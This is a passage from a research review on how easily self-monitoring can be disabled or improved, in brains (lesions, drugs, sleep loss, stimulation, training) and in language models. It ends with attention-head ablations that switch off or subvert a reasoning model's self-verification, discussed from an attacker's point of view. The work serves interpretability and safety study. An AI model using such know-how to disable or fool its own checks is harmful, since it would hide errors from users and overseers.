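Researchers also disagree about whether the cingulate is needed to handle conflict, such as having to name the ink colour when the word "yellow" is printed in red. Many theories say the cingulate detects such conflict and triggers more careful control. Fellows and Farah (2005) found normal performance on conflict tasks after cingulate damage, whereas di Pellegrino and colleagues (2007) found an impairment. Cipolotti, Mole and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive control & the anterior cingulate cortex*, analysed 176 people with focal brain injuries and found that performance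 on the ink-naming task depended on the left outer frontal cortex and not on the cingulate. The same method did detect an effect of damage to the brain's inner surface, where the cingulate lies, on a word-fluency task, so it could pick up effects of damage in that region. The study is strong evidence about coping with conflict but weaker evidence about noticing mistakes, because the ink-naming test scores overall performance and doesn't ask people to judge their own answers.

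Many of the disagreements probably come from small samples, which are hard to avoid because strokes rarely damage the cingulate alone. *Lesions of anterior cingulate cortex disrupt an electrophysiological signature of goal completion* (Oerlemans, Alejandro and colleagues, 2026) reports usable recordings from 68 people with frontal strokes. Of these, 17 had cingulate damage and six had damage in the specific area of interest on the right. In those six, the brain's response to feedback about success was almost absent (0.05 microvolts, compared with 0.81 in the other 62). This response depends on outside feedback, so it concerns learning how one has done rather than working it out unaided. A test of areas chosen in advance found a significant effect, but a search across the whole frontal lobe did not.

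### Silencing part of an animal's brain

Injecting the drug muscimol into a brain region quiets its neurons for a few hours. Researchers can then compare the same animal with the region active and inactive, before other parts of the brain have had much time to reorganise.

In *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) trained rats to judge which of two odours dominated a mixture and then wait for a reward that came after an unpredictable delay. The rats could give up and start another trial at any time, and they normally waited longer when they had chosen correctly. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, weakened this link, but the rats still chose as accurately as before.

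In *Causal neural network of metamemory for retrospection in primates*, Miyamoto and colleagues (2017) found two separate regions for monitoring memory in monkeys. The monkeys judged whether they had seen a picture in an earlier list and then bet on their answer. Silencing one prefrontal region made their bets less accurate for pictures from early in the list, and silencing another did so for recent ones. Neither changed how well the monkeys recognised the pictures. This single experiment shows the double pattern missing from the dots and words study.

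Komura and colleagues (2013), in *Responses of pulvinar neurons reflect a subject's confidence in visual categorization*, silenced part of the pulvinar, a region of the thalamus. Their monkeys sorted moving dots into categories but could decline and take a small, certain reward. With the pulvinar silenced, they declined more often but sorted no less accurately. They may have been monitoring themselves less well, but a monkey that had only become more cautious would also decline more often. Fleming and Dolan point out that when an animal declines in a task of this kind, it gives no answer to score, so the experimenter can't compare confidence with accuracy trial by trial. The pulvinar result is therefore better evidence that confidence can change separately from performance than that the accuracy of confidence can.

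These experiments are stronger evidence for separability than the surgical cases. The researchers had to know where to inject, which they learned from recordings or brain scans earlier in the work. Because the drug wears off, the experiments can't show whether monitoring recovers from lasting damage.

### Magnetic pulses and a disputed result

Researchers can briefly disturb a region of a person's brain by sending magnetic pulses through the skull. In the best-known attempt to impair monitoring this way, Rounis and colleagues (2010) applied a pattern of pulses meant to dampen the outer prefrontal cortex on both sides. Fleming and Dolan report that this lowered meta-d′ without affecting performance on a visual task. The harm appeared only after correct decisions, which suggests that the region helps to represent confidence rather than to catch mistakes.

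The result has not held up well. Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues ran two experiments with the same kind of stimulation and found no impairment (*Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex does not impair metacognitive visual awareness*, 2017). Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters (2018) replied that the rules Bor's team used to exclude participants had made a real effect harder to detect. They may be right, but I would not count magnetic stimulation as evidence that monitoring is easy to disable, because the effect disappears when participants are chosen more strictly.

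In other experiments, stimulating the prefrontal cortex improved self-monitoring. Rahnev, Nee and colleagues (2016), in *Causal evidence for frontal cortex organization for perceptual decision making*, stimulated three prefrontal areas in the same people. Pulses meant to disrupt the anterior prefrontal cortex made people's confidence track their accuracy more closely. Shekhar and Rahnev (2018), in *Distinguishing the Roles of Dorsolateral and Anterior Prefrontal Cortex in Visual Metacognition*, used single bursts during the task and again found better monitoring after anterior stimulation, while stimulation further back on the outer surface lowered confidence.

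This is hard to reconcile with the surgical patients, whose metacognitive efficiency halved after tissue was removed from roughly the same region. Shekhar and Rahnev's account could explain both results. They propose that the outer prefrontal cortex reads out the strength of the visual evidence and passes it to the anterior region, which forms the confidence judgement and may add other information, such as expectations or how earlier trials went. When this added information is irrelevant, a weak disturbance that reduces it would make confidence more accurate, but removing the region would also remove the judgement. Nobody has tested this by varying the strength of the disturbance in the same people.

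### When damage improves a function

Neurologists call an improvement caused by damage "paradoxical facilitation". In the classic example, from 1966, James Sprague removed the visual cortex on one side of cats' brains, and the cats stopped responding to objects on the opposite side. He then removed the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, on the undamaged side, and much of the response came back. The usual explanation is that the cats still had the ability to respond, but the intact colliculus had been inhibiting its partner on the damaged side, and removing it ended the inhibition.

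Something similar can happen in tasks that involve conflict. *Control over Conflict during Movement Preparation* reports that conflicting cues slowed movements to the right less than expected in patients who neglected one side of space after damage to the right parietal cortex. The cues tended to slow patients with damage elsewhere more. The parietal damage may have weakened the competing plan to move left, leaving those patients with less conflict to resolve rather than making them better at resolving it.

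Damage that removes an inhibitor could make a system check itself more often without making its checks any better, just as the cingulate patients' error wave became more frequent and less informative. The anterior prefrontal results are more interesting because they concern the accuracy of confidence, not its average level. If they are correct, one fairly crude intervention brought out a latent capacity for better monitoring. But an experimenter can remove an inhibitor only once, so any further improvement has to come from some other method.

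### Is monitoring easier to damage than other abilities?

The strongest human and animal results show that a brain can lose accurate confidence in an ability while keeping the ability itself. They don't show that accurate confidence is usually lost first. Fleming and colleagues reasonably excluded anyone with an IQ below 70, because such patients might not manage the tasks. But this also leaves out people whose injuries ruined perception, memory and monitoring together. Among the remaining patients, a selective loss of monitoring will look more typical of brain damage than it is.

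The same study also shows the reverse pattern. On a standard test of recalling a word list after a delay, where the average score is 100, the temporal patients scored about 80 and the healthy participants 99. The patients' metacognitive efficiency was not significantly different from normal for either dots or words. For these 11 people, a memory ability was easier to damage than the monitoring of their answers. The study by Cipolotti and colleagues, with 176 patients, comes closest to the number needed for the fair test described earlier, but it didn't measure confidence.

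There is no matching experiment in the other direction, because surgeons can remove brain tissue but can't add it. Fleming and Dolan describe a study in which healthy people with more grey matter in the right anterior prefrontal cortex had more accurate confidence. This hints at what a better monitor might look like, but nobody knows whether adding tissue there would improve monitoring or whether something else causes both. Estimating how hard it is to improve monitoring requires interventions that can either improve or impair it, such as drugs and practice.

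## Drugs, sleep loss, brain stimulation and practice

Researchers can give a healthy volunteer a drug one week and a placebo the next, then compare the two sessions. Drinking and losing sleep are common ways of lowering self-monitoring, so their effects provide a baseline for judging attempts to raise it.

### Alcohol

The best evidence that monitoring fails before performance comes from low doses of alcohol. Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2002), in *Alcohol consumption impairs detection of performance errors in mediofrontal cortex*, measured the error-related negativity, the dip in voltage that follows a wrong key press. Their participants were 14 male social drinkers, according to Scientific American's *Moderate Alcohol Consumption Clouds Brain's Ability to Detect Mistakes*. *Errors and Action Monitoring*, which reviews the experiment, reports that low doses didn't affect accuracy and slowed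 responses only from 352 to 360 milliseconds. But the same doses shrank the dip and eliminated the improvement people usually show in handling conflicting cues just after a mistake.

The brain's responses to the pictures didn't change at these doses, which counts against the idea that alcohol shrinks the wave just by blurring vision and leaving people unsure which key they should have pressed. Blurred vision could have that effect, since degrading the picture on the screen also shrinks the wave.

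*Advances in Electrophysiological Research* cites several other studies in which alcohol shrank the wave. These results don't show that drinkers miss their mistakes, since patients with cingulate damage had a nearly uninformative wave and still recognised their errors. Bartholow, Henry and colleagues (2012), in *Alcohol Effects on Performance Monitoring and Adjustment*, therefore asked drinkers directly. Their 67 participants had half a second to say whether a picture showed a gun or a tool, then pressed a key for "sure correct", "don't know" or "sure incorrect". A Black or white man's face appeared briefly before each picture, because racial stereotypes make "tool" a harder answer after a Black face. One group drank enough vodka to reach a breath alcohol level of about 0.09%. Another drank mostly tonic but believed it contained a moderate amount of alcohol, and a third knew their drink contained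 none.

| | No alcohol | Fake alcohol | Alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures identified correctly | 88% | 91% | 80% |
| Voltage after errors (microvolts) | −7.5 | −11.4 | −4.7 |
| Errors recognised as errors | 72% | 81% | 87% |

The drinkers had the smallest wave and recognised at least as many of their errors as anyone else. They also made more errors, and some of the extra ones may have been obvious slips that are easier to recognise. But they no longer made the usual adjustment after a mistake. A misleading face then slowed them by 26 milliseconds, compared with 12 in the fake-alcohol group. Bartholow and colleagues link this to mood. Alcohol reduced negative feelings, and in their statistical model that reduction accounted for part of alcohol's effect on both the wave and the adjustment. The link is plausible but unproven, because the experiment varied the drink and not the mood.

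At this dose, alcohol didn't clearly impair monitoring more than task performance. The reported statistics imply that drinking lowered accuracy by about 1.0 standard deviation and the size of the wave by 0.7 compared with the no-alcohol group. Compared with the fake-alcohol group, accuracy fell by 1.4 and the wave by 1.7. The idea that monitoring fails early therefore has support at low doses, but it seems that only the response to a mistake fails early, while awareness of the mistake survives.

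The fake drink enlarged the wave by 3.9 microvolts relative to the no-alcohol group, while real alcohol shrank it by 2.8. People who expect to be impaired may watch themselves more closely. The fake-drink group also recognised a higher share of their errors, but this could be chance in groups this small, so the larger wave may not have improved their checking.

### Sedatives and confidence in memory

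A single dose of some other drugs can evidently shrink or enlarge the wave too. *Neurochemical Enhancement of Conscious Error Awareness* (Hester, Nandam and colleagues, 2012) reviews experiments in which the sedatives lorazepam and oxazepam reduced the brain's response to errors, as did haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors. Amphetamine and yohimbine, which increase the activity of dopamine or the related chemical noradrenaline, enlarged it. The experimenters didn't ask participants whether they had noticed their errors.

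Memory studies test sedatives better, because they measure how well confidence tracks accuracy. *Unique Effects of Sedatives, Dissociatives, Psychedelics, Stimulants, and Cannabinoids on Episodic Memory* (Doss, Samaha and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed 10 datasets covering 28 drug conditions. Participants studied material, later tried to recognise it and rated their confidence. The sedative doses ranged from an ordinary sleeping pill (12.5 mg of slow-release zolpidem) to about four times a common clinical dose of triazolam. Some participants drank alcohol equivalent to four or five standard drinks in ten minutes.

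Sedatives taken before studying clearly impaired memory but rarely lowered metacognitive efficiency, the measure that corrects for task performance. The main exception was alcohol, which made confidence less informative for pictures of drinks.

Earlier studies had repeatedly found that sedatives damage people's insight into their memory. These studies measured that insight with gamma, a correlation between confidence and accuracy that falls when memory itself gets worse. Much of the apparent evidence that sedatives disable monitoring may therefore reflect their effect on memory.

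The reanalysis is also limited because none of its sedative datasets involved a dose given specifically for the memory test, which is when people judge their confidence. The datasets are therefore better evidence of whether a healthy monitor can cope with damaged memories than of whether sedation damages the monitor. Consistent with this, people who had taken THC, the main active ingredient in cannabis, before studying remembered less when tested two days later, yet their confidence was more informative than after placebo. Doss and colleagues suggest that people may have been more cautious because they suspected a drug had affected them.

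Drugs present during the test can lower efficiency. Clos and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine is a double-edged sword*, gave people haloperidol before they tried to recognise pictures learned the previous day. Recognition improved while confidence became a poorer guide to accuracy. This is stronger evidence than any of the sedative results that task performance and monitoring are separable, because general impairment can't explain the improved recognition.

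### Lost sleep

Researchers have studied sleep loss more than they have studied most drugs. *The impact of sleep loss on performance monitoring and error-monitoring* (Boardman, Porcheret and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 28 studies in which people slept less than six hours or not at all. The error-related negativity shrank in six of ten studies. A later wave, the error positivity, which researchers associate with consciously noticing a mistake, shrank in five of nine. Pooling the seven studies with usable data confirmed both reductions. *Neurophysiology of Sleep-Deprivation Part 1* (2026) also finds that the earlier wave often shrinks and that results for the later one vary.

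Sleep loss had less consistent effects on people's ratings of their own performance. Seven studies, using 14 tasks between them, found that it changed how accurate these ratings were. People underestimated themselves more on six tasks, overestimated themselves more on five and judged themselves more accurately on three. Someone who has been up all night may simply expect to do badly, which would improve their self-assessment on some tasks and worsen it on others.

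Sleep loss also worsens task performance, so it is unclear whether monitoring declines first. *A meta-analytic investigation of the effect of sleep deprivation* pooled 24 studies with 712 people and found moderately worse performance on tasks that require holding back a response, which most sleep researchers use to study errors. None of the studies in Boardman and colleagues' review corrected its measure of monitoring for task performance.

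In *Awareness of errors is reduced by sleep loss*, Boardman, Cross and colleagues (2024) asked participants to report their errors, which earlier work had not done. After several nights of restricted sleep, 27 people noticed fewer of their errors and took longer to notice them. But 14 people who were kept awake throughout showed no change in awareness or in either wave. It seems unlikely that partial sleep deprivation is harmful and total deprivation is not, so the second group may have been too small to reveal an effect. Having to report every error may also make tired people pay more attention to their mistakes, which would hide some of the effect of sleep loss.

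Money can apparently offset some of the effect of sleep loss too. In one of the reviewed experiments, sleep loss shrank the error-related negativity only in participants who weren't paid for good performance. If that result holds up, the tired brain could still produce the signal, and an incentive was enough to bring it out.

### A stimulant that helped people notice mistakes

Hester and colleagues tested methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, on 27 healthy men. Each man came in four times, a week apart, and took a capsule containing 30 mg of methylphenidate, one of two other drugs, or a placebo. He then watched a stream of colour words and pressed a button for each, except when a word repeated or appeared in its own colour. If he pressed by mistake, he had to report it by pressing a different button on the next word.

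The men noticed 91.1% of their mistakes on methylphenidate, compared with 80.5% on placebo. They also correctly held back on 54.2% of the 150 words that called for no response, compared with 50.2% on placebo. Together, these changes reduced the number of unnoticed mistakes from about 15 to about 6. On atomoxetine, which acts mainly on noradrenaline, the men noticed 85.1% of their mistakes, but the difference from placebo was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin, had no clear effect.

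The paper gives the effect on awareness as 2.34 standard deviations. Its means and standard errors imply about 0.9 when measured against the differences between people, which is still large. By the same calculation, the effect on holding back was about 0.2. Monitoring therefore changed more than task performance did, as it had with low doses of alcohol, but this time it improved. A capacity that shifts easily in both directions is better described as sensitive than as fragile.

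The awareness score counts only actual mistakes, so a greater readiness to press the error button would also raise it. Methylphenidate did not detectably change how people's response times shifted after a mistake, so it may have helped them notice mistakes without affecting the later stages of correction.

Amphetamines gave a similar but less certain result in memory tests. In the datasets that Doss and colleagues reanalysed, the drugs tended to raise metacognitive efficiency, most strongly when people took them both before studying and before the test, but memory itself hardly improved. One amphetamine seemed to lower efficiency when people took it just after studying, but participants in that dataset remembered so little detail, even on placebo, that the result needs repeating.

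Stimulants do much less for thinking in general. In a set of meta-analyses, Roberts and colleagues (2020) found an average benefit for healthy adults of 0.21 standard deviations from methylphenidate and 0.12 from modafinil, with no clear benefit from dextroamphetamine. Either methylphenidate helps people notice errors unusually well, or a study of 27 men overstated that effect.

More effort doesn't guarantee better checking. Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave people methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine or modafinil and asked them to pack the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit. The drugs made people spend longer and try more moves, but the value of what they packed fell slightly. Those who did better than average on placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs. The experiment measured problem-solving, not error awareness, but the difference between how much effort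 people made and how good it was resembles the difference between how readily someone checks and how well they check.

### Why one dose helps some people and harms others

Dopamine's effect on the prefrontal cortex seems to follow an upside-down U. With too little, neurons struggle to hold on to information about the task. With too much, their activity becomes suppressed or disorganised. A simple version of the curve is

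P = 1 − (x − 1)²

where x is the level of dopamine, 1 is the best level and P is performance. Suppose one drug raises x by 0.4 and another lowers it by 0.4.

| Starting level | P before | P after the raising drug | P after the lowering drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 1.4 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

Each drug helps one of these people and harms the other two. If all three take the same drug, average performance drops from 0.89 to 0.73, whichever drug it is. Performance reaches 1 for everyone if the first person takes the raising drug, the third takes the lowering drug and the second takes neither. So the curve makes it easier to harm performance than to improve it, but mainly for someone who doesn't know where each person starts on it.

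Some evidence fits this account. *Prescription stimulants in individuals with and without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder* describes a study in which methylphenidate improved working memory most in people with the lowest scores on placebo. Chance could produce part of that pattern, because anyone who happened to do unusually badly on placebo would look better on the drug. Studies of children with ADHD avoid that problem by choosing participants by diagnosis. *Methylphenidate Normalizes Frontocingulate Underactivation During Error Processing in Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* (Rubia, Halari and colleagues, 2011) reports that one dose restored a normal brain response to errors in 12 boys whose response had been unusually weak. *Motivational incentives and methylphenidate enhance electrophysiological correlates of error monitoring in children* (Groom, Liddle and colleagues,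 2013) reports that methylphenidate and rewards each strengthened the electrical signals of error monitoring in 28 children with ADHD.

Other evidence does not fit this account well. *Pharmacological Dopamine Manipulation Does Not Alter Reward-Based Improvements in Memory Retention* reports that levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, had no effect on healthy young people learning a movement. The researchers reasoned that these volunteers might already be at the top of the curve, in which case blocking dopamine should make them worse. They then gave haloperidol, which blocks dopamine, and it had no effect either.

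It can also be hard to tell whether a drug raises or lowers dopamine. Dopamine neurons have receptors that limit their own output. *Enhanced transformation of incidentally learned knowledge into explicit memory by dopaminergic modulation* argues that a low dose of haloperidol may block those receptors first and so raise dopamine. The people whose confidence became less informative on haloperidol may therefore have had too much dopamine rather than too little. If both a person's starting dopamine level and the direction of the drug's effect are unknown, a dopamine account can explain almost any result afterwards. It becomes testable only when researchers measure people's dopamine beforehand and predict who will benefit.

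### Propranolol, a blocker that improved monitoring

Disabling a brain system may sometimes improve monitoring. In *Noradrenaline blockade specifically enhances metacognitive performance*, Hauser, Allen and colleagues (2017) tested propranolol, a blood pressure drug that blocks one family of receptors for noradrenaline. They gave 40 mg of propranolol to 20 people, a placebo to another 20, and 400 mg of amisulpride, which blocks dopamine receptors, to a third group of 20. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who had taken what.

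Participants watched 1,100 moving dots for a quarter of a second, said whether the overall drift was left or right, and marked their confidence on a sliding scale. The computer kept adjusting the angle of the drift so that everyone found the task about equally hard. The propranolol group's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the placebo group's, by 1.26 standard deviations (p < 0.001). The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, speed, difficulty level or average confidence.

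The improvement came from errors, on which people on propranolol were less confident than the placebo group. When they were right, they were about as confident. This is a gain in discrimination, which lowering the threshold for doubt can't provide by itself. Hauser and colleagues didn't divide by task performance as meta-d′/d′ does, but they had matched difficulty across the groups, and the result held when they adjusted for the small remaining differences.

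They offer two explanations for the blocker's effect. Noradrenaline may amplify strong signals and dampen weak ones, which would hide fine detail that a confidence judgement could use. Alternatively, a burst of noradrenaline after a mistake may clear the evidence behind the decision when the person needs it to judge the answer. Under either explanation, the information was already there and the blocker preserved it. This resembles the latent capacity that Tsui's "Wait" brought out in language models.

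Whether noradrenaline has a distinct role is less clear. Amisulpride had no detectable effect, but the direct comparison between it and the noradrenaline blocker was borderline (p = 0.051). The blocker's benefit also fits poorly with the stimulant findings, since methylphenidate raises noradrenaline as well as dopamine and it improved error awareness. The methylphenidate study measured whether people reported their slips, while the blocker study measured their confidence in difficult perceptual judgements. More noradrenaline may help with the first and less with the second, but nobody has tested the same people on both tasks with both of these drugs.

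With 20 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant. Small studies that find a significant effect therefore tend to exaggerate it, and the true benefit of propranolol is probably below 1.26. Even half that benefit would be comparable to the effect of 0.09% alcohol on the error wave, and taking one ordinary tablet isn't obviously more demanding than drinking several glasses of vodka and tonic.

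### Weak electric currents

Electrical stimulation passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp, and reversing the current can reverse the effect. Reinhart and Woodman (2014) used this to both weaken and strengthen error monitoring in the same people, with electrodes placed to affect the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Current in one direction abolished the brain's response to errors, reduced people's adjustments after mistakes and slowed their learning, while the reverse current enhanced all three. Twenty minutes of stimulation improved performance for nearly five hours.

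This is one of the cleanest comparisons available because the equipment, dose and people were the same, and it shows little sign that lowering takes stronger stimulation than raising. Harty and colleagues (2014) measured error awareness directly in adults aged 65 to 86. Stimulating the right outer prefrontal cortex increased the share of errors they noticed, and a second experiment replicated the result. Stimulating the left side did not help. Each experiment had 24 participants, and older people miss more of their errors than younger people, so they had more room to improve.

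Both results are tentative because much of the current flows through the scalp without reaching the brain, and the effects of this kind of stimulation vary widely across people and laboratories.

### Practice

Training might produce a lasting improvement in metacognition, unlike drugs and brain stimulation, whose effects wear off. In their review, Boardman and colleagues recommend metacognitive training before sleep experiments because, they say, the ability improves with repeated exposure. The best-known evidence that training works comes from Carpenter and colleagues (2019). Over eight sessions, 29 people judged visual patterns and received feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy, while 32 others received feedback only on whether their judgements were right. The first group's confidence came to match their accuracy better, and the benefit carried over to a memory task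 they hadn't practised.

Part of that gain came from a change in how confident people were overall. Metacognitive efficiency also rose, which would mean that practice had improved the monitoring itself. But Rouy and colleagues (2022) noticed that participants weren't rewarded in the first session, which served as the baseline, and that the instructions for the confidence scale didn't match how it was rewarded. Either problem could create an apparent improvement. When they fixed both and repeated the training, they found moderate evidence that it had no effect.

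Self-monitoring therefore looks hardest to improve through practice. Eight sessions of feedback take far more time than swallowing a tablet, and the most careful test found no gain. Both studies used only a few hours of one kind of feedback, so people may still be able to learn to monitor themselves better. Nobody has tried to train people to monitor themselves worse under matching conditions, so there is no equivalent figure for lowering self-monitoring.

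### Ceilings, doses and unpublished results

Healthy volunteers' scores have more room to fall than to rise. On placebo, the men in the methylphenidate study could improve by at most 19.5 percentage points but could decline by 80.5. The drug produced more than half of the possible improvement, but measured in points, such a gain will always look modest beside a dramatic loss. *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* illustrates the problem on ordinary cognitive tests, where the drug had no effect and many participants scored at or near the maximum without it.

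Doses aren't matched between impairment and enhancement studies either. Researchers studying impairment can choose amounts that make people visibly drunk or leave them struggling to stay awake, while those studying enhancement usually give a single clinical dose, because higher doses carry risks without a medical reason to take them. A fair comparison would need several doses in each direction.

Unpublished failures could distort the comparison in ways that are hard to estimate. Boardman and colleagues found no signs of missing studies on sleep loss, but their analysis of the error waves included only seven studies, and a check on so few can easily miss them. The bias toward publishing positive results is probably stronger in enhancement research, where a drug that does nothing for healthy people isn't news. Correcting for that bias would make monitoring look harder to raise than the published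 studies suggest. Adjusting old sedative studies to account for poor memory has the opposite effect on the comparison, because it removes much of the evidence that monitoring was easy to lower.

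## Removing components from language models

A researcher can switch off one attention head in a language model, rerun the same problems and then switch the head back on. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) disabled a small model's check on its own answers by switching off 3 of its 576 heads.

### Three heads in a number puzzle

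The CountDown puzzle gives three or four numbers to combine by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 20, 14 and 40 can make 28 as 40 × 14 / 20. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on this puzzle alone, using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of supplying examples to copy. The model learned a rigid routine of trying one combination after another and labelling each "(this works)" or "(not 28)". The check therefore always happens just before the model writes "this" or "not".

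Lee and colleagues located the parts involved in four steps:

1. They collected about 328,000 activations from moments when the model had just finished an attempt, and fitted a simple classifier at each layer to separate solved from unsolved. It was usually more than 90% accurate after the first few layers, and it gave them a direction running from "unsolved" to "solved".
2. The small network in each layer consists of thousands of units, each of which adds a fixed vector to the activations. They picked the 50 per layer that pushed hardest towards "solved". Some of these units made words such as "success" and "correct" more likely.
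3. They looked for heads that spent at least 10% of their attention on the target number when an attempt was right, and found 33.
4. They ranked those 33 by how strongly their weights would activate the "solved" units, then switched heads off in that order until the check failed. Three were enough, all in layer 17.

The test used 300 puzzles that the intact model had solved and recognised as solved. With the three heads off, the model almost always labelled its correct solutions as wrong. As a control, the researchers switched off three random heads, five times over, and saw no comparable effect. Switching off the "solved" units in the later layers worked less well than switching off the three heads.

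The model also became useless for the puzzle. It kept searching after finding the answer and would have continued indefinitely, because the check triggered the stop. An attacker who wants a model to keep working but miss its errors would gain little from a change like this. *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* also reports that self-verification guides the outcome when two much larger models, gpt-oss 20b and 120b, work on a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

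That attacker would want the opposite failure, in which the model accepts wrong answers. Lee and colleagues produced some examples by adding the "solved" direction to the activations. In one, the target was 46, but the model reached 52 and wrote "Yes, we got it!" In another, it wrote that it had succeeded, then wrote "No luck" and carried on. They didn't measure how often this worked.

#### How small the intervention really was

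Three heads out of 576 is a tiny change, but finding them took hundreds of thousands of labelled activations and full access to the model's weights. The number also depends on how the heads are ranked. Lee and colleagues tried six other ranking methods, and with five of them, disabling the check completely took between 8 and 17 heads. One head appears in all seven sets, so it may matter more than the rest.

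The random control is weaker than it looks. Only 33 heads attended strongly to the target, so a random set of three has about a 16% chance of including one of them. Drawing random sets from those 33 would have been a harder test.

The experiment also provides little evidence about damage to other abilities. Lee and colleagues switched the heads off only when the model was about to write its verdict, so the heads were still working while it did the arithmetic. The model kept finding solutions partly because of this timing. Removing the heads permanently might do more harm.

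The check only compares the number the model has just written with a number in the prompt, and doesn't examine how the model got there. In one published example, the model tried 87 − 38 − 3 with a target of 46, which is a correct solution, but it miscalculated the result as 113 and wrote "(not 46)". Lee and colleagues say that many tasks don't supply the answer in the prompt and probably require a check based on general knowledge, whose location in the network is less obvious.

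### The same check in less specialised models

Lee and colleagues repeated the test on the original Qwen2.5-3B, without puzzle training, and on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model. They showed both models five worked puzzles so that the models would use the same labels.

| Model | Heads switched off | Share of all heads | Correct solutions labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, trained on the puzzle | 3 | 0.5% | Nearly all |
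| 3B, before that training | 3 | 0.5% | Noticeably fewer |
| 3B, before that training | 33 | 5.7% | Nearly all, counting those it then corrected |
| 14B, general reasoning | 351 | 18% | Nearly all, but it then corrected most |

In a typical case, the 14B model labelled a right answer as wrong and then wrote "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." Under a stricter rule that switched off fewer heads, the check failed completely in only 0.4% of cases and temporarily in another 25%. A looser rule, which switched off more heads, often made the model abandon the expected format.

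Lee and colleagues take the recoveries as a hint that the larger model has a larger checking circuit. This is plausible, but if the heads were off only while the model wrote its verdict, they were working again when it wrote "Wait" and could have made the comparison then. Keeping them off for the rest of the answer would show whether the model has another way to check its work.

Narrow training may explain why three heads were enough in the first model. Every check in its training was a comparison with a target in the prompt, so training could strengthen one good way of making that comparison, with no pressure to preserve others. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened a mechanism the original model already had. The two 3B models are the best evidence for this, since they differ only in training and in the worked examples. But the researchers chose the three heads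 for the trained model, and a different three might have worked better in the original.

The 14B result is harder to interpret. The model is larger and more general, its prompt was longer, and its "solved" direction was translated from the small model rather than found by fitting a new classifier. A better search might have found far fewer than 351 heads, so 351 is an upper limit on how many an attacker would need, as three is for the small model.

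This concentration also occurs in models that weren't trained on a single puzzle. *COMPASS (2026)* describes a search for heads whose activations distinguish a model's correct attempts from its incorrect ones. Many heads carry this information, but only a few change the answer when someone intervenes on them. A check would then be easy to disable where this information reaches the output. It could also be easy to strengthen there, and the method does steer those few heads to bring out better reasoning.

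### When the rest of the network compensates

Self-repair often makes removing a component less harmful than its normal contribution would suggest. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on an unrelated prompt. A later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, and some late layers that normally reduce the leading answer's score reduced it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score.

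It is not obvious why the model was robust to losing components. Some training methods switch off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them, but this model wasn't trained that way. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself may occasionally break components, which would favour networks that still work when this happens.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads in several families of models. If a head normally adds 0.5 to the score of the right word, and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly from one word to the next, and sometimes the network overcorrected. Perhaps 30% of the repair involved no spare part, because it came from a routine step that rescales the activations and so amplifies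 whatever remains after a head is removed.

#### Backups or counterweights

A well-studied example is how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", and three attention heads are responsible for much of this prediction. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the model's preference for the correct name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each group alone.

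In an intact model, a backup that does nothing until it is needed looks like a useless component. Gong and colleagues therefore measure how much damage removing each head does before and after the main heads are removed, and rank the heads by how much that damage grows. Their ranking scored 0.94, where 1 means every known backup ranks above every other head and 0.5 is chance. The best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.67.

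The search needs about two measurements per head, or roughly 3,800 for a model with 1,920 heads. Someone who already knows the main components can therefore look for the backups with fairly little compute.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent backups were active all along. They studied four models judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two units were responsible for just over half of the signal separating "true" from "false". Other components normally pushed against that signal, and when the researchers weakened it, the opposition weakened in proportion. Ahmad and colleagues call these components counterweights, and describe each one's contribution as

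E = b + gλ

Here λ is the strength of the main signal (1 for normal, 0 for absent and −1 for reversed), and b and g are constants. A counterweight has a negative g. If b is 0.5 and g is −1.5, the component contributes −1 in the intact model and 0.5 once the signal is gone. It seems to have switched from opposing the answer to supporting it, although it follows the same rule in both cases.

Of 81 components that the main units could influence, 68 responded in this way, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays that passed the signal on. The lines also predicted responses at strengths that the researchers had left out when fitting the lines. Those strengths lay between the ones used for fitting, so other smooth curves might have predicted the responses equally well.

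Seven of the ten heads that could be tested in GPT-2 Small's name-finding circuit were also counterweights. This challenges the description of those heads as dormant backups, but doesn't contradict the damage Gong and colleagues measured. With either counterweights or backups, a network can keep its answer after losing the part that normally produces it. A counterweight responds predictably and may be visible in the weights beforehand, whereas a truly dormant backup appears only after the main part is gone.

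None of these experiments removed a self-check. The true-or-false task came closest, but the models judged statements supplied by someone else. No one has tested whether self-checking has more or less backup than recalling a fact.

### Interpreting a removal

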